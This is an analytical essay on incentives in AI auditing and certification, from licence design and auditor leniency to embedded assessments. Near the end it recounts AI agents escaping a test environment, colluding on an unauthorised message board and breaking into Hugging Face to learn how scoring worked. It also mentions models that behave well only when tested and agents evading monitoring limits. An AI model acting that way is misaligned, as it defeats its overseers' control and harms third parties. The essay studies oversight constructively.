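A permit can also reveal private information if developers have to pay to apply for it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies licences whose value depends on test results. For example, a regulator that wants only developers whose systems pass a certain test more than 80% of the time could charge an entry fee of 10, then let a developer earn up to 12.5 if its system passes a single test and nothing if it fails. A developer with a pass rate of *q* can expect to earn up to 12.5*q*, which is more than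 the fee only if *q* is above 80%, so developers below the standard stay out. This works even though one noisy test is weak evidence of a system's pass rate, because each developer knows its own rate and uses it to decide whether to apply.

Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme like this can separate compliant developers from the rest only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems also counts as non-compliant, which is a strict condition. (The set of non-compliant results must also include its boundary.) A minimum for a single pass rate meets the mixture condition, but a checklist of several criteria often doesn't.

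Suppose a system must pass more than 80% of the time on both a security test and a medical-advice test. System X passes 100% of the security tests and 70% of the medical ones, and system Y does the reverse, so neither complies. But a company that sends each request to X or Y at random has a pass rate of 85% on both tests. Its expected earnings from any licence are the average of what X and Y would earn. Licence terms that keep out X and Y therefore also keep out the mixture, along with an ordinary system that scores 85% on both tests. The regulator must either let in some systems that fail or turn away some that comply.

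The scheme assumes that developers know their own pass rates and care only about average profits. It seems best suited to faults that occur often enough to affect those rates, such as bias or unreliable answers. A small chance of catastrophe would hardly change what a developer expects to earn from a licence. The scheme also would not keep out a developer whose model behaves well only during tests.

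### Effort moves to what the audit measures

A developer facing penalties has a reason to reduce the harms an auditor is likely to find, which may not be the ones that matter most. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an auditor who sees statistics about several kinds of harm. To protect people in the data, the audit adds random noise to each statistic, and a fixed privacy budget limits the statistics' overall accuracy. The auditor announces how it will divide this budget and its capacity for follow-up investigations among the harms. The developer then chooses safety work to minimise the sum of its exposure to the audit and the cost of the work.

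The worked example has three harms of equal size, but society cares three times as much about the first as about each of the others.

| | Equal attention to all three | Most attention to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's effort on the first harm | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Developer's effort on each of the others | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| First harm remaining | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Each of the others remaining | 0.84 | 0.95 |
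| Total harm, weighted by importance | 4.19 | 3.97 |

Concentrating on the first harm reduces the weighted total by about 5% but raises the unweighted total by about 3%, because the developer neglects the harms that the auditor no longer watches closely. If the three harms in fact mattered equally, the change would make things worse. Keeping the schedule secret wouldn't help much in this model if the developer could guess how much attention each harm would get on average.

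Burnat and Davidson prove that uneven audit attention is harmful in a symmetric case with two harms, when the less visible harm counts for at least as much as the other. They measure the harm that remains after the developer responds, giving more weight to harms the audit observes poorly. Outside that case, uneven attention can help or hurt. The developer in their model cares only about harm the audit can detect, so the model probably overstates the neglect by a company that also fears accidents. The problem doesn't depend on privacy rules, since any auditor with limited time must examine some risks more closely than others.

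### Added safety and added speed

Developers may also speed up development when systems become safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies this idea to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Faster capability research improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to make the technology safe. A catastrophe caused by any one company destroys the prospects of all three.

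The baseline assumes that the companies spend 5% of their computing power on safety and 50% on capability research. At those shares, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. These figures are illustrative and come mostly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then imposes higher safety shares on all three companies to represent audits that succeed in increasing safety work.

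| Safety share imposed | Capability research share if they race | Risk of catastrophe if they race | Risk if a common rule also sets their speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The companies speed up because, once extra safety work has removed much of the danger, another month of delay removes less of it, so delays that used to be worthwhile no longer are. In the race, a company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard rate added up over the whole period) by about 0.083, whereas a rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025.

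Gan's results for more productive safety research imply that with a safety share of 25%, the risk would have fallen to roughly 46% if the companies had kept capability research at 50%. Speeding up cancels about a quarter of that improvement, so racing companies are still much safer with the extra safety work than without it.

Audits may be stronger than they look in the comparison with a common rule. At the usual safety share of 5%, that rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power and lengthens the 18 months to 69. If the rule could delay the companies by at most 12 months, the risk would still be 47%, not far below the 53.6% from raising the safety share to 25% without limiting speed.

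The model fixes the amount of safety work instead of letting companies choose it, so the calibration can show what might happen if audits increased safety work, but not whether they would. Gan acknowledges that companies with a choice would move computing power from customers to safety, because serving customers adds nothing to their payoffs in the model. For the same reason, research and safety use all the computing power in the last row of the table, leaving none for customers. A company that needs revenue from customers would have less room to speed up.

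Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. This seems right for audits that only check safety controls. An audit that could delay a launch until the safeguards were ready would also limit speed, but the calibration doesn't cover that case.

### Whether weak safety rules backfire

A speed-up that cancels only part of a safety improvement still leaves the world safer. But in a 2025 model by Laufer and colleagues, where one company provides an AI model and another adapts it for customers, a weak rule can even make the world less safe than having no rule.

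A minimum safety requirement could reduce total safety work if it leads the provider to leave more of the work to the company that adapts the model. Suppose that without a rule, the provider does 4 units of safety work and the other company adds 3, for a total of 7. A new rule requires the finished product to have at least 5. The provider can now do only 1 unit, knowing that the other company must add the remaining 4. If that company does no more than the rule requires, the total falls from 7 to 5.

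In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds no such effect in a model with one provider and several competing companies that adapt its system. Minimum safety levels raise investment whether they apply to the provider or to the other companies. The order of decisions matters. The provider first chooses its safety work, then bargains with each company over fees, and the companies add their own safety work before they compete for customers. A safer system lowers a company's costs from accidents, which helps it win sales from its rivals. The provider shares this benefit through the fees, so it has a reason to invest even if nobody holds it responsible for accidents.

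The provider may still invest too little, because the fees don't fully reward it for the value its safety work creates. The companies that adapt the system generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profits, because each gains partly at its competitors' expense. Tsoy also finds that strict rules reduce profits, which could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's simplified safety costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. Tsoy's own model makes other assumptions that favour safety rules, namely that extra safety training never makes the system less useful and that the companies selling the product bear the cost of its accidents. These assumptions may suit the errors the model covers, such as toxic answers or bad legal advice. The model explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, where most of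 the harm would fall on people outside the supply chain. For those risks, a minimum standard that applies directly to the provider would at least stop safety rules from backfiring as they do in the example, because the provider could no longer leave the safety work to somebody else.

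## What auditors gain from a lenient or a strict report

The auditors in the examples so far either reported what they found or exaggerated the danger. Many real auditors have a reason to understate it, because the company they examine chooses and pays them and can hire someone else next year.

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of 2 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five more years. If an unfavourable report would end the relationship, honesty costs the auditor 10. A regulator that fined auditors 40 for a false report would have to catch more than a quarter of false reports to make honesty more profitable. Even if clients never ask for anything improper, lenient auditors keep more clients than strict ones, so the market gradually fills with lenient auditors.

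A lenient report misleads the customers and regulators who rely on it. With test A from the earlier sections and a 10% prior probability of danger, a clear result lowers the probability to 2.4%. If the auditor reported half of its alarms as clear, the probability of danger after a clear report would be 6.6%, above society's threshold of 5%. The auditor could report up to 30% of its alarms as clear without pushing the probability above that threshold.

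A reputation for accuracy can also be worth money to an auditor, if readers learn which auditors were wrong and trust their later reports less. This restrains auditors only weakly where failures are rare or hard to trace.

### Honest certifiers that reveal little

A certifier that never lies can still choose to reveal very little. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) shows that in some markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

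The five developers from the section on voluntary disclosure illustrate why. Their safety scores are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. Suppose the certifier gives every applicant the same certificate, and customers would expect a score of 20 from a developer without one. All five then apply, and customers expect a score of 60 from each. Even the worst developer gains 40 from its certificate, so the certifier can charge each of them nearly 40 and collect almost 200. If it published exact scores instead, developers with low scores wouldn't pay. It would earn the most by charging 30 to the three developers with scores of 60 or more, for a total of 90.

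A minimal standard becomes useful when some products are worth less than nothing to customers. Certifying those products would lower what customers pay for every certified product, so the certifier rejects them. But because the certifier's income depends on what customers will pay, it has no reason to reject an AI model that serves them well and endangers other people.

The certifier has to reveal more if developers choose how much to spend on quality, since they would have no reason to spend anything if everybody got a certificate. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* studies this case and finds that a monopoly certifier still provides only noisy signals.

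The certifier may also prefer to leave some sellers untested. In Asseyer and Weksler's *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a profit-maximising certifier arranges for only a fraction of sellers to learn their quality. This creates the situation Dye studied, in which a silent seller may be hiding a bad result or may have no result. A regulator seeking maximum transparency would choose a less precise test that gives the market more information.

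Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Skreta and Veldkamp (2008), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, are less hopeful about credit ratings. In their model, the issuer of a financial asset can obtain several ratings and publish only the most favourable. The published ratings are then too high on average, although every agency's own estimates are unbiased.

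The bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. Suppose their errors are independent and normally distributed. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the higher of two ratings is too high by 0.6 points on average. If it is 10 points, as it might be for a complicated asset, the higher of two is too high by 5.6 points and the highest of three by 8.5. If a second rating cost the equivalent of 2 points, an issuer would buy one only for the complicated asset.

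This could explain why ratings were not obviously inflated until assets became more complex, even though issuers had paid for them since the 1970s. Skreta and Veldkamp find that more competition among rating agencies makes the problem worse, because it gives issuers more ratings to choose from. Having investors commission the ratings reduces the bias but could cause the market for information to collapse, perhaps because each investor would rather let another one pay.

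The two results on competition differ mainly in who controls what the public sees. Competition seems more likely to help if certifiers publish every result, and to hurt if clients can discard results they dislike. AI evaluations probably resemble ratings of complex assets, since competent evaluators can test different things and reach different conclusions. If a developer could commission three confidential assessments and publish only the best, it would get a flattering result without corrupting anyone. A public register of every assessment a developer commissions would make this harder.

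### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on changing auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

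As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw a firm's certificate for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so the auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the usual arrangement. The others got a new one with four parts:

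1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

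Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the usual arrangement, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the two groups.

| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

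Auditors under the usual arrangement reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. These auditors often made up figures just below the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. Because the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, the improvement didn't come only from honest firms joining the scheme.

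Plants under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty comparison plants. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

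The share of readings within the legal limit rose by under 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The increase was small because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and generally remained above the limit. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator ordered a closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants with readings above ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of its actions against plants with readings up to 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

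The experiment tested all four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues offer two pieces of weaker evidence. Reported pollution under the new arrangement rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests the bonuses mattered, but this assumes nothing else changed then. Under the usual arrangement, auditors also reported more accurately at plants where their work had recently been re-checked, perhaps because they realised more checks could follow.

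The parts also probably depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditor, they could shop for a lenient one even with a central pool. Without re-checks, auditors could accept higher pay and continue to invent readings. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the work. A government that copied only one part might therefore see little improvement, even though the full package succeeded.

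Some AI safety claims are harder to check than emissions. A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, and two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar results. A re-check would also work well for an AI developer's score on a fixed test, perhaps better than for pollution, because the model can stay the same while a plant's emissions vary from day to day. It would work less well for a judgement that safeguards are adequate, because two honest auditors could disagree and there would be no correct answer to compare their judgements with.

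Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of similar plants, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and an assessor may need months to understand one of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to invest in learning about a client. The other large difference is that Gujarat's regulator had utilities cut off at about 10% of the plants at least once in the year before the study, whereas few AI developers have faced anything comparable.

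### Rewards that keep auditors vigilant

The bonuses in Gujarat rewarded accuracy, whether or not the plant was clean. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) argues that paying auditors for each violation they find would undermine auditing in AI, even though it might look more efficient.

They model a *regulatory market*, in which a government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to use private regulators that it licenses, which act as auditors. Each auditor decides whether to pay for good evaluation tools and staff, and companies see this choice before deciding how safe to be. Some companies are always safe, some never are, and some are safe only when their auditor is careful. The model uses *evolutionary game theory*, in which auditors and companies tend to copy the strategies of others who earn more.

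Bova and colleagues compare two kinds of reward. A *bounty* pays the auditor only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A *vigilant incentive* always pays, unless the government finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Suppose the reward is 3, careful auditing costs 1 more than careless auditing, a careful auditor catches 80% of unsafe companies, and a careless one catches none. If the government discovers every miss, an auditor's profits are:

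| How companies behave | Bounty: careful auditor | Bounty: careless auditor | Vigilant incentive: careful auditor | Vigilant incentive: careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The top row shows the problem with bounties. A careful auditor makes companies behave safely, so it has nobody to catch and loses money. Auditors then become careless and companies become unsafe. The vigilant incentive pays the auditor for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for detecting it.

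A careful auditor must catch enough unsafe companies to change what companies do, and the government must check the auditors. With a reward of 3, careful auditing is more profitable in the top row only if the government discovers more than a third of misses. If companies would be safe anyway, auditors earn more by being careless, as the bottom row shows.

The reward shouldn't be too generous either. In the model, safety precautions slow companies down, and when the risk is low and the advantage of speed is high, society would prefer them to skip some precautions. In those cases, stronger auditing leads to what Bova and colleagues call overregulation. They find that regulatory markets balance these concerns better than direct government regulation when the risks are uncertain.

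The model matches each of 50 companies with one of 50 auditors, so it leaves out the original conflict of interest, which is that companies choose their own auditors. If unsafe companies could pick careless auditors, careful ones might lose most of their clients before the government discovered any problems the careless ones had missed.

### Who pays AI assessors now

There is no settled standard for funding outside assessments of AI companies, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded assessor, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

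Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's Claude models, according to Anthropic. A group of evaluators has since argued in an open letter that embedded assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

A tie like this can matter more than the audit fee. Suppose an assessor makes a profit of 1 on an audit and expects 20 from its other work for the same client. If a critical report raised the chance of losing that work by 5 percentage points, the expected loss would equal the profit from the audit. Readers of a favourable report would therefore find it hard to rule out leniency. But this doesn't show that Accenture will be lenient, and a large firm may have more reputation to lose.

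Tom's Guide reports that the nonprofit METR did its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, so METR had no fee at stake. This does not show that METR always refuses payment. An unpaid assessor still depends on the developer for access, which it may want again for the next model.

Nonprofit assessors need money to pay their staff. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that philanthropy has helped but is unpredictable and too small to support a large system. They also point to conflicts of interest that don't involve fees. Assessors who used to work at AI companies may still own shares in them, and others may hope to work there later.

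### Licensed verifiers that compete

US legislators have shown the most interest in licensed private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire *independent verification organisations* to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five such organisations. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not fully protect them from liability.

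The best case for this approach is that AI changes too quickly for detailed government rules. Fathom, the nonprofit that has promoted the idea most actively, proposes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that governments set the safety outcomes and leave competing experts to work out how to verify them. Verifiers could then develop better tests without waiting for new legislation. An article in Fortune (2026) adds that other industries already limit self-assessment. Drug companies, for example, don't have the final say on whether their trial results are good enough.

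LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under these proposals. Licensing verifiers doesn't remove their reward for leniency, though the threat of losing a licence could outweigh it if the government regularly re-checked their work. Gujarat's auditors also needed a certificate, but without re-checks that requirement didn't keep them honest.

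Legal protection makes a lenient certificate more valuable. Suppose the danger is 10% and the developer in the numerical case would have to pay for all the harm to outsiders, so it would hold the model back. A certificate that removed this liability would make release worth 5 to the developer, while society would still lose 10 on average. The developer would therefore pay up to 5 for a certificate it shouldn't get. Connecticut's protection is more limited, so it gives developers less reason to seek a lenient certificate.

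### Taking the choice away from the developer

A public body could assign the verifiers instead. The best support for this comes from Gujarat, since an auditor has little to gain from pleasing a client that can't dismiss them. The public body could still draw on private expertise by licensing several verifiers and giving more work to the accurate ones.

A shortage of qualified assessors may limit how well assignment works. If only three organisations could evaluate a particular model and two had business ties with its developer, a random draw would either include assessors with a conflict of interest or leave only one to choose from. The public body would also need enough expertise to judge the assessors and enough independence from politicians who want a particular company to succeed.

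Developers could move in this direction without a new law by pooling the money. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to which each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their 2025 estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period.

A fund protects an assessor from one angry client, but if contributions were voluntary, companies could together threaten to leave a fund whose assessors were too strict, and a reckless company might never join. A compulsory levy would solve both problems. The fund would still need something like Gujarat's re-checks, because an assessor who can't lose a client may have little reason to work hard.

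### When the assessor's own money is at stake

LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing 150 in harm to outsiders, so that claims average 15. An insurer that estimates the chance at 6% and charges 9 will lose 6 on average, whereas an auditor that makes the same error keeps its fee.

An accurate premium can also correct the decision of a developer that couldn't afford the damages. Because the premium rises with the danger, it lowers the developer's release threshold to society's 5%, as full liability would.

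Once the developer has bought insurance, though, it has less reason to be careful, a problem known as *moral hazard*. Insurers can respond by inspecting clients, making them bear part of each loss, or refusing to cover those who take too few precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm only when these measures outweigh the loss of caution. According to the paper, insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, because market pressure already encourages some care over product failures and smaller risks.

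Insurers don't always make the effort. The paper cites critics who found insurers underpricing risks to win market share, and encouraging clients to tick boxes or hide information. Competition on price can therefore reward leniency in insurance as it does in auditing. To avoid this, the paper proposes a mandate that would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. This insurer would cover a few major developers against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The mandate would rule out pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure. The paper's author works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

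Some losses are too large for any insurer. If the insurer in the example had only 60 to pay claims of 150, it would lose at most 60, however bad the accident. A premium based on that loss would put the developer's release threshold at 9.1%, the same as liability capped at 60. Expecting a government rescue would weaken the incentive further. A catastrophe that destroyed the insurer, or the courts, would leave nobody to pay. Insurance therefore seems most useful for losses that are large but still payable, while a release limit or a veto would suit the worst ones better.

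Insurers would also need auditors. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see how their clients use AI models or whether those clients have the safeguards they claim. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims. If an insurer hired the auditor, a report that understated the danger would cost the insurer money. The auditor might then lean towards strictness, especially if the insurer were a monopoly and could pass the cost of excessive caution on to its customers.

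Other buyers could create similar pressure without a mandate. Fortune (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, who founded a nonprofit to promote AI audits, expects insurers, investors and large business customers to demand them. The nonprofit's funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer, so some organisations that help shape this debate also have an interest in its outcome.

### When the auditor makes the same mistakes

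An auditor with no financial ties can still be a poor check if it relies on the same AI model as the system it examines. Auditors increasingly use AI to search records and test other systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that independence has three parts: who controls the auditor, whether the two systems share components, and whether the audited side could have altered the evidence. They grade each part from 0 to 3 and use the lowest of the three as the audit's overall grade, because strength in one part doesn't make up for weakness in another.

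Suppose the audited system and an AI auditor each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss 4%. If the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

0.04 + 0.16*ρ*,

which is 12% when *ρ* is 0.5 and 20% when it is 1. In the last case, the auditor finds nothing that the system missed.

Adding more auditors of the same kind helps surprisingly little. If every pair among *n* auditors has a correlation of *ρ*, together they provide as much information as

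*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine auditors are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of nine AI judges from seven model families that found them to be worth roughly two independent votes, so using different families may not be enough either.

In their model, all systems that share a component miss some of the same faults. Suppose each system misses 20% of faults, and half of those are missed by every system with the component. Even a very large panel of auditors with that component would then leave 10% of all faults undetected, while a single auditor with the same error rate but independent errors would leave 4%.

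Human reviewers share no software with the system, but they may find the same cases difficult. Ghanem and Al-Bander point to an older experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. The correlations for AI audits are largely unknown, and Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed several of the numbers in their simulations. Re-checks could measure the correlations if the re-checker used different models and methods. In Gujarat, the colleges used the same technology and procedures as the auditors, which made it easy to spot invented readings but would have hidden any fault in the method.

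## What external assessors of AI companies may see and publish

An assessor with accurate tests, a secure income and no ties to the developer may still have no effect on a release. Its influence depends on what it can see, whether it sees this before the developer decides, whom it may tell, and whether anyone has to act on its findings. Most outside evaluators used to work remotely, sending requests to a model and studying its answers. In 2026 a few began working inside the companies, and some published the terms they had agreed to.

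### What an audit can conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. A good result roughly means that the system did well in the tests, provided the company described it accurately. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company, so it can also assess matters such as internal use of models and safety decisions.

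At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor relies even less on trust in the company. The auditor could rule out company deception serious enough to affect the audit's conclusions only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels unachievable for now. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Test A from the earlier sections illustrates the value of a higher level. It flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a clear result lowers a 10% probability of danger to 2.4%. Now suppose that half of all dangerous models have a fault the assessor can't find, because the evidence lies outside the audit or the developer has disguised it. The test would flag only 10% of these models, the same rate as for safe ones. Of every 100 dangerous models, 55 would get a clear result instead of 20, and the probability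 of danger after a clear result would be 6.4%.

This probability is above society's 5% release threshold, so the developer would release a model that a well-informed auditor would want to hold back. The probability stays below 5% only if fewer than about a third of dangerous models have faults of this kind. At AAL-1, an auditor largely has to assume that the share is small, while higher levels give the auditor ways to check.

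Conclusions also go out of date. A company can change a model or the software around it within days, so Brundage and colleagues want assessors to state the conditions under which each finding holds. The finding would lapse when those conditions no longer apply.

### Working inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out how assessors could work inside a developer. In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

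The main argument for this is that some risks come from how a company uses its models internally. An outsider who can only query a model can't find out whether the company would notice if that model misbehaved on the company's own network. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments cover at least three subjects:

- whether the company's monitoring detects harmful actions by its internal AI agents, and whether staff follow up on the alerts
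- whether those agents can get around the limits on what they may do
- whether models deceive people or exploit flaws in their tests at any stage of development and use

Under one proposal, a developer would grant any request for information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would tell the assessor. The first embedded assessment at a frontier AI developer was much narrower. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

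Assessments can take place when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after an event such as a serious incident, or unannounced. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment. A strong reason to agree is that an assessor who arrives after a model's launch can at most persuade the developer to withdraw it, and a model cannot be withdrawn once its weights are public.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

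In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research then went to OpenAI to investigate how the agents had behaved.

Hugging Face could detect an intrusion from its own records, but it couldn't see what the agents had written to each other. METR's report of 26 August describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Someone who knew only about the break-in could easily have blamed one faulty agent and recommended a fix that didn't address agents working together.

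The inquiry also shows how much the amount of access matters. Reuters reports that the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on the incomplete set.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the researchers had six days but still couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also far too much material for a few people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, who found that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Full access is of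 limited use to an assessor that lacks the staff or reliable tools to study what it receives.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the published report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. However, they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in writing and editing. An unpaid assessor faces this pressure when it needs the developer's permission to return.

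### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded assessors could publish. The companies feared that assessors would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals.

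Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

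A right to approve a report is much stronger than a right to redact it, because a company that withholds approval can keep even the conclusion from the public. Anthropic's reason for treating new evaluators differently is understandable, since they may not know which details are sensitive. But the public also knows least about how trustworthy new evaluators are, and an approval right makes their favourable reports harder to believe.

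Trade secrets are hard to separate from evidence about risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing power and training as examples of what the company can't share publicly. An assessor may need this information to explain why a model learned to behave badly or how soon a more dangerous one could follow. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions.

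One safeguard under discussion was to stop assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would also keep those assessors from comparing results across companies, which is one of the main benefits of outside assessment. In the earlier example of three developers with the same training method, an assessor embedded at the developer with the clear result would miss the other two developers' alarms.

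METR has shown that one organisation can work with several competitors. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If companies worry about leaks between rivals, an assessor could place a separate team at each company and let a small group compare the teams' conclusions.

### What readers can infer from a report

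Charnock and colleagues distinguish four degrees of publication. What an outsider can infer under each follows largely from the earlier argument about silence.

| What becomes public | What an outsider can infer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Very little, since there may have been no review |
| A notice that a review took place | A finding probably exists. Silence about it is a bad sign if the developer could have published it, but means nothing if the rules forbid publication whatever the result |
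| A summary report | The assessor's overall judgement, which the reader has to take on trust |
| A detailed report | How the assessor reached its judgement, how strong the evidence is and what it couldn't examine |

The difference between the last two rows can determine whether a release looks acceptable. In the earlier comparison, a clear result from test A put the danger below society's 5% threshold, but a clear result from the weaker test B left it above. If a summary gives only "no serious concerns" and doesn't describe the test, readers can't tell which case they are in.

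Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first and could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The assessor would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction mattered to its conclusions.

Two METR reports show why it is useful to state whether redactions removed important evidence. The Frontier Risk Report states that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can therefore treat the published evidence as nearly complete. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's warning that some of the findings that most informed the study's conclusions about risk were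 redacted.

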